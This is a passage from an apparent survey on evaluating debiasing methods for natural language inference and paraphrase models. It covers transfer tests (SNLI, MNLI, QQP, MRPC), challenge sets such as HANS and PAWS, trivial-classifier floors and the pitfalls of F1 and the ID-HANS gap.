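Methods for unknown biases are partly a response to this problem. Utama and colleagues used only training data to choose the settings of their biased model. They required it to be right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen and to make more than 90% of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9. For QQP, an easier task than MNLI, they therefore trained it on only 500 examples for four passes. They used the same setting on every task for weakening the biased model over time. Their results on HANS were close to those with overlap features. Reweighting scored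 68.6% with the automatic biased model and 69.2% with overlap features, and product of experts scored 68.5% and 67.9%, respectively.

This is better evidence of generalization than a gain from a model built on HANS's own definitions. It is still not a blind test, because HANS and PAWS were public when Utama and colleagues developed the method, and a method that failed on them would have been hard to publish. Utama and colleagues also used overlap and hypothesis-only classifiers to check that their biased models had learned the intended shortcuts. They concede that this may seem to go against the spirit of working without prior knowledge, but consider it necessary.

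He and colleagues argue, though, that a method can't perform well on shifted data without some knowledge of how that data will differ, and one of their experiments shows why. They put the name of a label at the start of each SNLI hypothesis. In training it was the right label with a chosen probability and otherwise a random one, and in testing it was always random. When 90% of the training examples carried the right label, ordinary models lost about 20 points, while models trained with DRiFt lost about 5 at most. When all of them did, every method was reduced to guessing. Nothing in such a training set shows whether to rely on the planted word or the meaning of the sentences, so a method needs outside information to prefer one, either given directly or built in as an assumption, such as that models learn shortcuts first.

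Using prior knowledge is therefore legitimate, provided it doesn't come from the challenge set. A researcher who knows how the training set was made could know that hurried annotators negate the premise without ever seeing a challenge set, but finding the best value of a penalty on HANS requires testing on HANS. Teney and colleagues propose evaluating the same trained model, with the same settings, on held-out training data and on several test sets that differ from it in kind and degree. NLI studies usually include the held-out evaluation already. Testing on several kinds of difference is harder with HANS alone, since all of its 30 templates test versions of one shortcut.

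## Testing on another dataset of the same task

HANS and PAWS test for a shortcut that their makers had already identified. A transfer test runs the model on another dataset for the same task, built from different texts and with different annotators. This is closer to practical use, where inputs rarely come from the same source as the training data. But the score is harder to interpret, because the two datasets differ in many ways besides their shortcuts.

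### Procedure and direction

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the baseline and the debiased model on the source dataset.
2. Freeze both models, so that nothing in the target dataset can change their weights.
3. Write a rule that converts the models' labels into the target's labels.
4. Run both models on the target's test pairs and compare their scores.

SNLI and MNLI have the same three labels, so predictions carry over directly. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) trained on SNLI and tested on datasets with several labelling schemes. SciTail, which comes from science questions, has only entailment and neutral, so they counted contradiction predictions as neutral. Some targets have only "entailed" and "not entailed", so neutral and contradiction both count as "not entailed", as on HANS. JOCI, a common-sense inference dataset, uses a five-point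 scale. They treated the lowest point as contradiction, the highest as entailment and the three in between as neutral.

A rule for mapping one dataset's labels onto another's can cause errors. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested their SNLI models on QQP, treating "duplicate" as entailment and "not a duplicate" as neutral. But one sentence can entail another without meaning the same thing. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", but the two sentences are not paraphrases. Under this rule, a perfect inference model would label them duplicates and be marked wrong.

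Fine-tuning on the target differs in that the model continues training on labelled target examples before the test, so the score measures how much the earlier training on the source dataset helps. In a separate test of this kind, Belinkov and colleagues trained models on SNLI, with and without debiasing, and then fine-tuned them on growing amounts of MNLI or of SICK, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs. On MNLI, training on SNLI first helped a lot when there was little MNLI data, but the debiased models gained little or nothing over the baseline. On SICK, the debiased models beat the baseline with most amounts of data, especially the smallest. Fine-tuning also lets a model learn the target's own shortcuts, so a high score afterwards is weak evidence of which shortcuts it had before.

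It also matters which dataset is used for training and which for testing. Belinkov et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. train on SNLI and test on MNLI and about ten other datasets. *FairFlow* (Cheng and Amiri) trains on MNLI and tests on SNLI, and for paraphrases it trains on QQP and tests on MRPC. Cheng et al. use the same training and test sets in their study of small models trained to copy debiased ones.

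Transferring from SNLI to MNLI seems harder than the reverse. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' BERT baseline, trained on SNLI, scored 90.5% on the SNLI test set and 74.4% on matched MNLI, while Cheng and Amiri's baselines lost less than 6 points on average going from MNLI to SNLI. The two studies used different models, but a likely reason for the gap is that SNLI's premises are all photo captions, while MNLI's come from many genres.

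### Shared and different shortcuts

Debiasing can only raise a transfer score if the shortcut does worse on the target than real reading does. Suppose the baseline decides a share u of the target's pairs by a shortcut, which gives the right label for a fraction r of them. The debiased model decides those pairs by comparing the two sentences, and gets a fraction a of them right. If the models agree on all other pairs, the transfer score changes by

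change = u · (a − r).

With u = 20% and a = 70%, equally successful debiasing can lower or raise the score on the target, depending on how often the shortcut is right there. If the shortcut is right 80% of the time because the target has the same shortcut as the source, the score falls by 2 points. If the shortcut carries no information and is right a third of the time, the score rises by about 7 points. If it is right only 10% of the time, the score rises by 12 points.

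Belinkov and colleagues estimated how far SNLI's shortcuts extend to other datasets by training a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and testing it on each of them. On MNLI, its accuracy was near 45%, about 10 points above always guessing the most frequent label. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model, trained on MNLI itself, had scored about 55%. So, measured against that baseline, training on SNLI hypotheses gives roughly half the gain of training on MNLI hypotheses. This is unsurprising, since crowdworkers wrote both sets of hypotheses under similar instructions. Both datasets also contain the word-overlap shortcut.

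Transfer between SNLI and MNLI, in either direction, is therefore a poor test of whether a method removes these shortcuts. A method that removes them completely loses correct guesses on the target dataset, just as it does on held-out data from the source. A small drop in the transfer score may even be a sign of success, but it cannot be distinguished from a real loss of ability using that score alone.

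On the other targets, the SNLI hypothesis-only model did worse than always guessing the most frequent label. Belinkov and colleagues conclude that those datasets have different shortcuts, or none. The evidence for this is weaker than for MNLI, because SNLI's three labels are equally common. A model trained on SNLI spreads its answers across all three, so it will do worse than the most-frequent-label baseline on any target with lopsided labels, even if some clues carry over. A reviewer also pointed out that two datasets can have the same shortcut in different words, which this test could miss. Belinkov and colleagues reply that their word vectors, which place similar words close together, may reduce the problem.

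They also trained hypothesis-only models on each target's own data. On four targets (SICK, DPR, MPE and ADD-ONE-RTE), these models did no better than always predicting the most frequent label, so there is no sign of a hypothesis shortcut there. A debiased model's gain on one of these datasets therefore can't come from a shared hypothesis shortcut, which makes it more informative than a gain on MNLI.

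### Twelve targets for models trained on SNLI

Belinkov and colleagues started from the idea that a model can't ignore the premise if its job is to predict the premise. By Bayes' rule,

log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H),

where P is the premise, H the hypothesis and y the label. They treat the middle term as a constant. Training should then make the label likely given both sentences and unlikely given the hypothesis alone.

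Their first method adds a hypothesis-only classifier that shares the main model's hypothesis encoder, which turns the hypothesis into a vector. The classifier learns to predict the label, but its gradient is reversed at the encoder, so the encoder learns to make that prediction harder. The second method replaces some premises with random ones from other examples, keeps the labels, and also reverses the gradient. In a toy task where an extra letter marked every entailed hypothesis in training, the baseline relied on the letter and scored 50% on test data without it. Both methods reached 100% with strong enough settings.

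They then trained InferSent, a pre-BERT model that encodes each sentence separately, on SNLI. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues later ran a similar test with BERT. They tested the debiased focal loss and product of experts, using a hypothesis-only biased model. The table gives the baselines' accuracy and each method's change from its baseline in points. The three columns after the target names are from Belinkov and colleagues, and the last three are from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues.

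| Target | InferSent baseline | Hypothesis classifier | Random premises | BERT baseline | Focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 45.9 | +1.4 | −2.1 | 74.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| MNLI mismatched | 47.6 | +1.7 | −3.9 | 74.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| SciTail | 58.1 | −0.5 | −7.1 | 67.6 | +1.7 | +3.8 |
| ADD-ONE-RTE | 66.2 | 0.0 | +17.3 | 87.3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| JOCI | 41.5 | +0.2 | −1.9 | 50.1 | +1.1 | +0.8 |
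| MPE | 57.7 | +0.5 | −5.3 | 69.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| SICK | 25.6 | +1.8 | +31.1 | 57.1 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| DPR | 49.9 | +1.1 | −0.5 | 49.5 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| SPR | 52.5 | +6.5 | +12.9 | 59.9 | +1.6 | +2.6 |
| FN+ | 50.9 | +1.6 | +6.2 | 53.2 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| GLUE diagnostic pairs | 38.5 | +2.0 | +4.7 | 54.1 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Hard part of SNLI | 68.0 | −1.8 | −12.4 | | | |
| QQP | | | | 67.8 | +1.5 | +0.8 |

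The hypothesis classifier improved the score on nine of the twelve targets, left one unchanged and lowered two. Eight of the nine gains were at most 2 points. Random premises raised the score on five targets and lowered it on seven, with much larger changes.

With BERT, both losses improved the score on ten of the twelve targets. On QQP, accuracy rose from 67.78% to 69.28% with the focal loss and 68.61% with product of experts. On matched MNLI, it fell from 74.40% to 73.58% with the focal loss and 73.61% with product of experts. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had not expected a gain on MNLI, because its shortcuts are similar to SNLI's. Over the ten targets that improved, the average gain was 1.2 points for the focal loss and 1.1 for product of experts, and eight of the ten gains from product of experts were below 1 point. By the formula above, if the shortcut carries no information and a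 = 70%, a gain of 1.2 points means that debiasing changed how the model decides on about 3% of the pairs.

Some of the larger gains are less impressive than they look. On SPR, the converted dataset from Poliak and colleagues' study, always giving the most frequent label scores 65.4%. The best InferSent result on SPR, with random premises, is also 65.4% (52.5 + 12.9), so the model may have learned to give that label almost every time. None of the BERT models reached that level. On DPR, which has two labels, every model scores close to 50%.

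The model that gained 17.3 points on ADD-ONE-RTE lost 49.6 points on SNLI. Its SNLI accuracy fell to about 35%, roughly what a model gets there by always giving the same label. Such a model will do well on a two-label dataset if the label it gives is the more common one.

The gain of 31.1 points on SICK starts from a baseline of 25.6%, well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found problems in the implementation behind those results, including a bug in how InferSent pools its word vectors, a loss averaged where it should have been summed, and skipped examples in some targets. After they fixed these, their InferSent baseline got 54.1% on SICK. They also retested the two methods of Belinkov and colleagues, which beat the baseline on four targets and fell below it on eight. But they list the same scores for both methods on all twelve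 targets, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake.

Their own methods did better with the corrected InferSent. The focal loss improved accuracy on ten targets and product of experts on nine. Most of the average gain from product of experts came from SPR and QQP. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.5% on SPR, still below that of always predicting the most frequent label, and from 61.8% to 66.4% on QQP. The average gain on the other ten targets was 0.6 points.

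### Settings chosen on the target

Both studies chose the debiasing strength separately for each target, using that target's development set. Belinkov and colleagues tried 36 combinations of two settings for each method. In the BERT experiments, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried seven values of the exponent in the focal loss and seven of a similar setting in product of experts. They had chosen not to use target development data when testing on HANS and the hard subsets, but argued that transfer targets contain different amounts of SNLI's shortcuts and so need different amounts of debiasing.

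Choosing a model using the target dataset is reasonable if someone has a few labelled examples from it. But it makes the test easier than it appears, because the choice of model can still change with the target even though the weights are frozen. Each column of the table can contain up to twelve different models, so there may be no single model that achieves all the gains in that column.

It also favours the debiased models, because ordinary fine-tuning has no debiasing strength to select. Suppose debiasing had no effect and transfer accuracy varied across training runs with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of seven runs would on average be 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.7 points, and the best of 36 about 2.1 standard deviations. The gain on the test set would be smaller, because a development set identifies the best run imperfectly. Still, many of the gains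 from product of experts are only about 0.7 points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues don't report how much the transfer scores vary across runs.

The GLUE diagnostic pairs avoid most of this problem, because both studies selected the settings for them on MNLI. BERT gained 0.7 and 0.6 points there. With 1,100 pairs, the sampling error of each score is about 1.5 points, so these gains are weak evidence too. The consistency of BERT's gains is better evidence of a real effect. Both losses improved the score on all ten targets that don't share SNLI's shortcuts but not on either part of MNLI, as the formula predicts.

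Belinkov and colleagues found some further support by using stronger settings for the hypothesis classifier than in their first search. The gains on MNLI shrank to 0.3 and 0.6 points, but the gain grew to 11.0 on SICK, 5.4 on FN+ and 3.1 on GLUE. The score on SciTail, where the method had failed, rose by 2.7. Scores fell by 1.8 points on SNLI, 2.2 on JOCI and 4.2 on the hard part of SNLI. They suggest that the hard part still contains shortcuts. Another explanation is that the method removes useful information from the hypothesis vector, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues objected.

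### Edited training pairs

Transfer tests have also been the main check on counterfactual augmentation, a way of changing the training data by hand. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues gave crowdworkers existing SNLI pairs and asked them to make the smallest edit that would change the label. For example, changing the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" to "There are animals indoors" turns an entailment into a contradiction. Workers could also edit the premise instead. The same hypothesis then appears with all three labels, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can't tell which label is right.

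*PairCFR* (2024) lists 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones. Each original has four edited versions because workers changed the premise and the hypothesis separately to produce each of the two other labels. The training set has about 1,700 originals, or 8,300 pairs including the edited versions.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether counterfactual edits help a model on new data. They trained RoBERTa-base on three sets: the 8,300 original and edited pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 originals alone. They drew the ordinary sample five times and trained 20 models on each set, varying the seed, learning rate and batch size. They compared median accuracy on the MNLI development sets.

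The augmented set did better than the 1,700 originals but no better than the same number of ordinary pairs. So the edits helped by adding data, as new pairs would have. Huang and colleagues point out that if an edit takes a worker as long as writing a new pair, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits.

They suspect the benefit comes from variety in wording. The augmented set has about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, twice as many as the originals (21,500) but only about 70% as many as the ordinary sample (60,200). An edited pair repeats most of its original, so it teaches the model fewer new expressions.

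MNLI is a poor test of the edits' expected benefit, though, because it shares SNLI's hypothesis shortcuts. A model that stopped using them would lose some correct guesses on MNLI, which could hide an improvement in reading. Equal scores therefore don't prove that the model still uses the shortcuts.

The challenge sets are a more direct test, and the results are not encouraging. On most of Naik and colleagues' stress tests and the GLUE diagnostic pairs, models trained on the augmented set did about as well as those trained on the ordinary sample. On the negation test, they did worse than models trained on either of the other sets, including the much smaller set of originals. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, which is plausible because adding "not" is one of the shortest ways to change a label. All their models scored below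 3% on HANS, presumably counting only the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong label.

Huang and colleagues still consider edited pairs useful for testing, where experts can write them to target a specific weakness. They think expert guidance might also make the pairs better training data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) further studies when such data help. *PairCFR* trains on the same edited SNLI pairs but adds a contrastive loss so that the model learns from each original and its edited versions together.

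### From Quora questions to news sentences

Paraphrase transfer from QQP to MRPC changes more than transfer between SNLI and MNLI. For example, a model trained only on labelled pairs of questions is tested on pairs of news statements. In a typical positive pair from MRPC, reproduced on ACL's *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, both sentences report that a man named Amrozi accused his brother of distorting his evidence, but they mention at different points that he called his brother "the witness".

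Paraphrase also means something different in the two datasets. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes the QQP task as finding questions that share the same intent. By that standard, two questions that need different answers are not paraphrases. MRPC's judges, however, accepted pairs with small differences in content. A model that has learned Quora's standard perfectly could therefore reject news pairs that the judges accepted, and these would count as errors.

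The word "paraphrase" is ambiguous. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic*, note that one common definition requires different wording, which would exclude two identical sentences, while another requires only the same meaning. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) tests this with three versions of a prompt, which ask a language model whether two sentences are "paraphrases", "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content".

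Class balance differs as well. About 37% of QQP pairs are duplicates, while 67% of MRPC pairs are paraphrases. A model trained on QQP learns that "duplicate" is the less likely answer. To correct for MRPC's balance, one would have to multiply its odds for "paraphrase" by

(0.67 / 0.33) / (0.37 / 0.63) ≈ 3.5.

If the model gives a pair a probability of 0.30, the corrected probability is 0.60, so the answer changes from "not duplicate" to "duplicate". Anything that makes a QQP model answer "duplicate" more often can therefore raise its score on MRPC, even if it is no better at comparing the sentences' meanings.

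Product of experts, as Clark and colleagues use it, can overstate a QQP model's odds of "duplicate" by a factor of about 1.7. This is an error on QQP, but on MRPC it supplies about half of the correction the model needs, on a logarithmic scale. A method that pushes a model towards "not a duplicate", as reweighting did on PAWS, would do worse on MRPC for the same reason.

Nearly all of MRPC's pairs have high overlap, so a model that follows QQP's overlap shortcut will answer "paraphrase" for most of them and be right about two-thirds of the time. In the formula above, r is about 0.67, and removing the shortcut helps only if the model gets more than 67% of the affected pairs right without it. This makes MRPC a much milder test of the shortcut than PAWS, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer for most pairs. QQP's other shortcut, how often a question recurs, is of little use in MRPC, where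 most sentences appear only once according to Chen and colleagues.

A change in the QQP-to-MRPC score can therefore come from less reliance on overlap, from a shift in how readily the model answers "paraphrase", or from a better fit to news text or to MRPC's definition of a paraphrase. Reporting the area under the ROC curve could separate out the second cause, because it measures how often a model scores a paraphrase above a non-paraphrase, regardless of class balance or cutoff. Adjusting the cutoff on a few labelled MRPC pairs would also help. The order of the two sentences in a pair also adds noise. Chen and colleagues trained and tested BERT on MRPC and found that swapping the sentences changed its answer on 8.5% of pairs, although order has no bearing on whether they are paraphrases.

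### What non-paraphrases teach

The clearest evidence on paraphrase transfer comes from datasets other than MRPC. In *GAPX*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) trained models on QQP, PAWS or PIT (Twitter sentence pairs) and tested them on the other datasets and on WMT, which pairs machine translations with human reference translations.

They argue that most of the trouble comes from the non-paraphrases. Two sentences can differ in meaning in countless ways, and each dataset contains only a few. QQP's non-duplicates are questions on related topics, most of those in PAWS have swapped words, and those in WMT are bad translations. A model can learn to recognise one kind of difference and miss the others.

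Zhou and colleagues first measured the distance between the datasets. They trained a model on the source, used it to label 1,000 pairs from the target, trained a second model on those labels, and tested it on the source. As a control, they did the same with 1,000 pairs from the source itself. The distance is how much lower the score is with target pairs than with source pairs. Samples from the same dataset gave distances around 0, with a standard deviation of about 2, so they treated anything above 4 as a different distribution. The distance was only 2.8 from QQP to PIT and 3.4 from PIT to QQP, probably because both contain pairs on similar topics from social platforms. The distance from QQP to PAWS was 43.7.

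To test the argument about non-paraphrases, they trained two separate models that predict the second sentence from the first, one on paraphrases and one on non-paraphrases. The combined score for a pair is

S = log P(s₂ | s₁, paraphrase) − log P(s₂ | s₁, non-paraphrase).

A positive score means "paraphrase". On the seven transfer tests with a distance above 4, using both models gave an average accuracy of 55.6%, while using only the paraphrase model gave 71.3%. BART, the underlying language model, averaged 59.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. On tests within a dataset or between QQP and PIT, the paraphrase model alone scored 70.4%, against 80.0% for BART. What a model learns from a dataset's non-paraphrases thus helps on that dataset but hurts on distant ones, like the shortcuts in NLI. Zhou and colleagues also built a version that estimates how unusual a test pair is compared with the training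 data and relies less on the non-paraphrase model for very unusual pairs.

They also tried product of experts, which didn't raise BERT's accuracy on any of the seven tests. BERT averaged 55.0% with it and 56.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. Their biased model saw only the first sentence of each pair, imitating the hypothesis-only model in NLI. The main shortcut in QQP is overlap, which requires both sentences, so the method was probably aimed at the wrong shortcut. Zhou and colleagues likewise attribute the result to the difficulty of finding the right biased model.

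### Training on MRPC

Published results for models trained on MRPC and tested on QQP are hard to find, probably partly because MRPC is much smaller. *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification* (2019) lists 4,076 training pairs for MRPC and 384,348 for QQP, 94 times as many.

 

MRPC's training set is small and has only 1,323 non-paraphrase pairs, so the examples that contradict any one shortcut may number in the dozens, and debiasing methods depend on those examples. The small training set also makes results vary more from run to run, even on MRPC's own test set, and transfer scores usually vary even more.

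The usual way of training a biased model, on a small sample of the data, also works less well when the dataset is small. Utama and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 MNLI pairs or 500 QQP pairs. With 4,076 pairs in total, the main model would train on only two to eight times as much data as the biased one. It might then also rely mostly on shortcuts, and the two models' errors would be too similar for the biased model to be useful in debiasing.

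The experiments of Zhou and colleagues show roughly how much accuracy is lost by training on fewer pairs. Their BERT, trained on only 10,000 QQP pairs, scored 82.6% on QQP, while Chen and colleagues' BERT, trained on the full dataset, scored 90.1% on different test pairs. Their PIT training set has 5,332 pairs, close to the size of MRPC. BERT trained on it scored 77.0% on PIT and 69.4% on QQP. With product of experts, the QQP score dropped to 63.6%, about the same as always answering "not a duplicate" if the test pairs have QQP's usual mix of labels. MRPC's sentences come from the news, so it is probably further from QQP than PIT is, and its results could well be worse.

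Label quality also matters more in a small dataset. Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, separately measured how much the word order and the vocabulary change between the sentences of each MRPC pair. They proposed corrections to the dataset, and models trained on the corrected version generalised better.

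## The four scores side by side

Most of the studies described so far report two or three of the four scores. Cheng and Amiri's *FairFlow* reports all four for seven methods, each applied to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, so its results are useful for practising reading the scores together. These language models date from 2018 and 2019 and are tiny by today's standards (BERT-base has about 110 million parameters), so we can't infer from their scores how current systems behave.

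The seven methods are FairFlow and six others, for which Cheng and Amiri used the settings in each method's own paper. Earlier sections covered four of the six: debiasing masks, kernel whitening, product of experts and READ. The other two are LWBC, which steers training with a committee of biased classifiers, and IEGDB, which also uses many biased classifiers (50 in this comparison). For natural language inference, every model is trained on MNLI and tested on four datasets: held-out MNLI pairs, the stress tests of Naik and colleagues, HANS, and SNLI as the transfer test.

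### Changes from the baseline

The first row of the table gives the baseline's accuracy, and the other rows give each method's change from it in points.

| Method | BERT: ID | Stress | HANS | SNLI | RoBERTa: ID | Stress | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.4 | 55.8 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 81.0 |
| Debiasing masks | +0.3 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −2.6 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
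| Kernel whitening | −1.1 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −1.2 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| Product of experts | −0.6 | +2.0 | +5.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −2.7 | +3.1 | −0.3 |
| LWBC | −1.2 | +2.5 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −3.5 | −6.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| IEGDB | +0.1 | +4.3 | +6.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −2.9 | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| READ | −4.8 | +2.5 | +7.7 | −7.1 | −2.8 | −1.8 | +3.9 | −2.5 |
| FairFlow | +0.5 | +7.8 | +7.7 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.9 | +4.0 | +0.2 |

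With RoBERTa, all six rivals gained on HANS and lost on the stress tests, and none gained on SNLI. Whether the rivals appear to help or do harm therefore depends on which test a reader looks at.

With BERT the pattern is less regular. READ and FairFlow tied for the largest HANS gain, but READ also had by far the largest losses on the ID test and SNLI. Product of experts and IEGDB gained on the stress tests and HANS and barely changed on SNLI. Debiasing masks and kernel whitening had almost no effect on HANS and lost about 2 points on the stress tests.

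GPT-2 started lower on every test:

| Method | GPT-2: ID | Stress | HANS | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.4 | 54.0 | 52.1 | 75.2 |
| Debiasing masks | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Kernel whitening | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Product of experts | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −3.3 |
| LWBC | −5.9 | −3.2 | −1.1 | −3.8 |
| IEGDB | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| READ | −2.9 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
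| FairFlow | +1.8 | +1.6 | +4.0 | +1.5 |

The two tables together contain 18 trials of a rival method on a language model. HANS accuracy rose in 11 of them. Of those 11, stress accuracy rose in four and SNLI accuracy in one, where the HANS gain was 0.1 points. So a HANS gain was a poor predictor of gains on the other two tests.

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, without any debiasing, adds 3.7 points on the ID test, 19.5 on the stress tests, 5.7 on HANS and 0.9 on SNLI. No debiasing method came close to that gain on the stress tests, though READ and FairFlow raised BERT's HANS score by more than the switch to RoBERTa did.

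A method's results also depend on the task. On Quora question pairs, LWBC with BERT beat the baseline on all four tests, by 0.5 points of F1 on the ID test, 13.9 on the stress test, 8.4 on PAWS and 5.6 on MRPC. With RoBERTa it fell below the baseline on all four, by 0.3 to 0.9 points.

FairFlow is the exception. Cheng and Amiri report ten scores for each of three language models (four for inference, four for paraphrase, and two for their gene and phenotype task), and FairFlow beat the baseline on all 30. That is a strong result if it holds up, but some of the gains are very small, such as 0.2 points on SNLI with RoBERTa, and Cheng and Amiri don't report how many runs each score comes from or how much the scores vary between runs.

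Changes on different stress tests can cancel out in the stress column. Across the types of stress test, the baseline had a mean of 60.1 and a standard deviation of 9.3, averaged over the three language models. The six rival methods had means close to the baseline's, between 58.7 and 60.9, but smaller standard deviations, between 5.6 and 7.3. They probably did better than the baseline on the tests where it was weakest and worse on those where it was strongest. FairFlow had the highest mean, 64.7, and the smallest standard deviation, 5.1.

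### Comparing each score with its floor

On HANS, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and the GPT-2 baseline scored 52.1%. The rival methods changed the GPT-2 score by between −1.1 and +0.7 points, so they all stayed within 3 points of 50%. These changes are therefore weak evidence about whether any of those methods removes the shortcut.

Floors matter even more for the paraphrase tests, because the classes there are unequal and the scores are F1. If a share s of the test pairs are paraphrases, a classifier that always answers "paraphrase" has precision s and recall 1, so

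F1 = 2s / (1 + s).

For MRPC's test set, *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) lists an accuracy of 66.5 and an F1 of 79.9 for this classifier, in line with the 0.80 given earlier. For PAWS, the floor should be based on the share of paraphrases among the 677 Quora pairs used for testing. *Improving word mover's distance by leveraging self-attention matrix* (2022) gives this share as 28.2%, so the F1 floor is 44.0. The share in the whole Quora part of PAWS is 31.3%, which would raise the floor to 47.7.

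The table sets the F1 scores of the models trained on QQP against these floors.

| Method | BERT: PAWS | MRPC | RoBERTa: PAWS | MRPC | GPT-2: PAWS | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "paraphrase" | 44.0 | 79.9 | 44.0 | 79.9 | 44.0 | 79.9 |
| Baseline | 40.8 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Debiasing masks | 44.7 | 62.1 | 49.1 | 68.7 | 57.3 | 74.9 |
| Kernel whitening | 45.1 | 62.7 | 50.2 | 68.9 | 58.3 | 77.2 |
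| Product of experts | 42.5 | 63.1 | 50.3 | 68.5 | 61.5 | 80.1 |
| LWBC | 49.2 | 67.4 | 43.9 | 67.4 | 55.8 | 75.4 |
| IEGDB | 50.6 | 60.5 | 50.2 | 68.3 | 58.2 | 76.2 |
| READ | 46.7 | 61.7 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| FairFlow | 51.5 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 68.6 | 64.7 | 80.4 |

On MRPC, 22 of the 24 models score below the floor, and the other two are less than a point above it. The models may still be able to tell paraphrases from other pairs, because F1 depends on the cutoff as well as on how well a model ranks the pairs. A model with a precision of 80% that finds only half of the true paraphrases has an F1 of about 62, close to the BERT baseline's score. Models trained on QQP lean towards "not a duplicate", so they are likely to miss true paraphrases in this way.

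With GPT-2, all six rival methods beat the baseline on MRPC by 10 to 15 points, the most consistent large gain in the paper. LWBC gained 10.3 points even though it scored below the baseline on the ID test, the stress test and PAWS. The simplest explanation is that these models answer "paraphrase" more often. Product of experts and FairFlow scored almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "paraphrase".

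All of this assumes that the scores are F1 for the paraphrase class. Cheng and Amiri don't define their F1, and their public repository describes the method but contains no code. The main alternative is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which has different floors:

| Trivial answer and measure | PAWS | MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Always "paraphrase", F1 of the paraphrase class | 44.0 | 79.9 |
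| Always "paraphrase", macro F1 | 22.0 | 39.9 |
| Always "not a paraphrase", macro F1 | 41.8 | 25.1 |
| Always "paraphrase", accuracy | 28.2 | 66.5 |
| Always "not a paraphrase", accuracy | 71.8 | 33.5 |

With macro F1, every MRPC score in the paper would be at least 20 points above the floor.

There is good indirect evidence that the scores are for the paraphrase class. Wang and colleagues, who developed READ, converted the published PAWS accuracies of confidence regularization (91.0% on duplicates and 19.8% on non-duplicates) to an F1 of 46.1, which is the F1 of the duplicate class. Macro F1 would be 39.1. Their BERT scores for READ are 79.6 on MNLI, 84.5 on QQP and 46.7 on PAWS. Cheng and Amiri list the same three numbers, so the two papers very likely use the same F1, and Cheng and Amiri may have taken the figures from the READ paper.

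Accuracy on PAWS has the opposite problem, because always answering "not a duplicate" gets 71.8%. The best method compared in *DBR* (2025), a form of reweighting, scores 57.4%, so a model that had learned to reject every pair with high overlap would beat every method there. That model's F1 for the duplicate class would be zero, but F1 rewards a model that accepts every pair. Reporting accuracy on each class separately, as Gao and colleagues do, avoids both problems. In their table, plain BERT gets 96.9% of the duplicates right and 9.8% of the non-duplicates.

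### The gap between ID and HANS

Some papers report the ID score minus the HANS score as a separate result to summarize robustness. A smaller gap is supposed to mean that a model relies less on the shortcut.

With BERT, the baseline's gap between its ID and HANS scores is 84.4 − 60.7 = 23.7 points. FairFlow and READ both score 68.4 on HANS, but FairFlow's gap is 16.5 points and READ's is 11.2. READ's smaller gap doesn't show that it is more robust, because the difference comes entirely from its ID score, which is 5.3 points lower than FairFlow's.

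LWBC with GPT-2 lowers the ID score from 80.4 to 74.5 and the HANS score from 52.1 to 51.0. The gap between them shrinks from 28.3 to 23.5 points only because the ID score falls further.

The change in the gap is the ID change minus the HANS change. For READ with BERT, this is −4.8 − 7.7 = −12.5, and more than a third of this apparent improvement comes from lost ID accuracy. Reporting the two changes separately makes that loss visible and takes no more space.

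Zero isn't a meaningful target for the gap either. MNLI has three labels and HANS has two, so a model that guesses at random gets about 33% on MNLI and 50% on HANS, for a gap of −17 points.

### When a loss on one test is worth it

READ with BERT loses 4.8 points on MNLI and gains 7.7 on HANS. Whether that is a good trade depends on what inputs the model will meet. Suppose that a share q of them resemble HANS and the rest resemble MNLI. The overall change in accuracy is then

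change = (1 − q) · ΔID + q · ΔHANS,

where each Δ is the method's change from the baseline. When ΔID is negative and ΔHANS positive, the change is zero at

q = −ΔID / (ΔHANS − ΔID).

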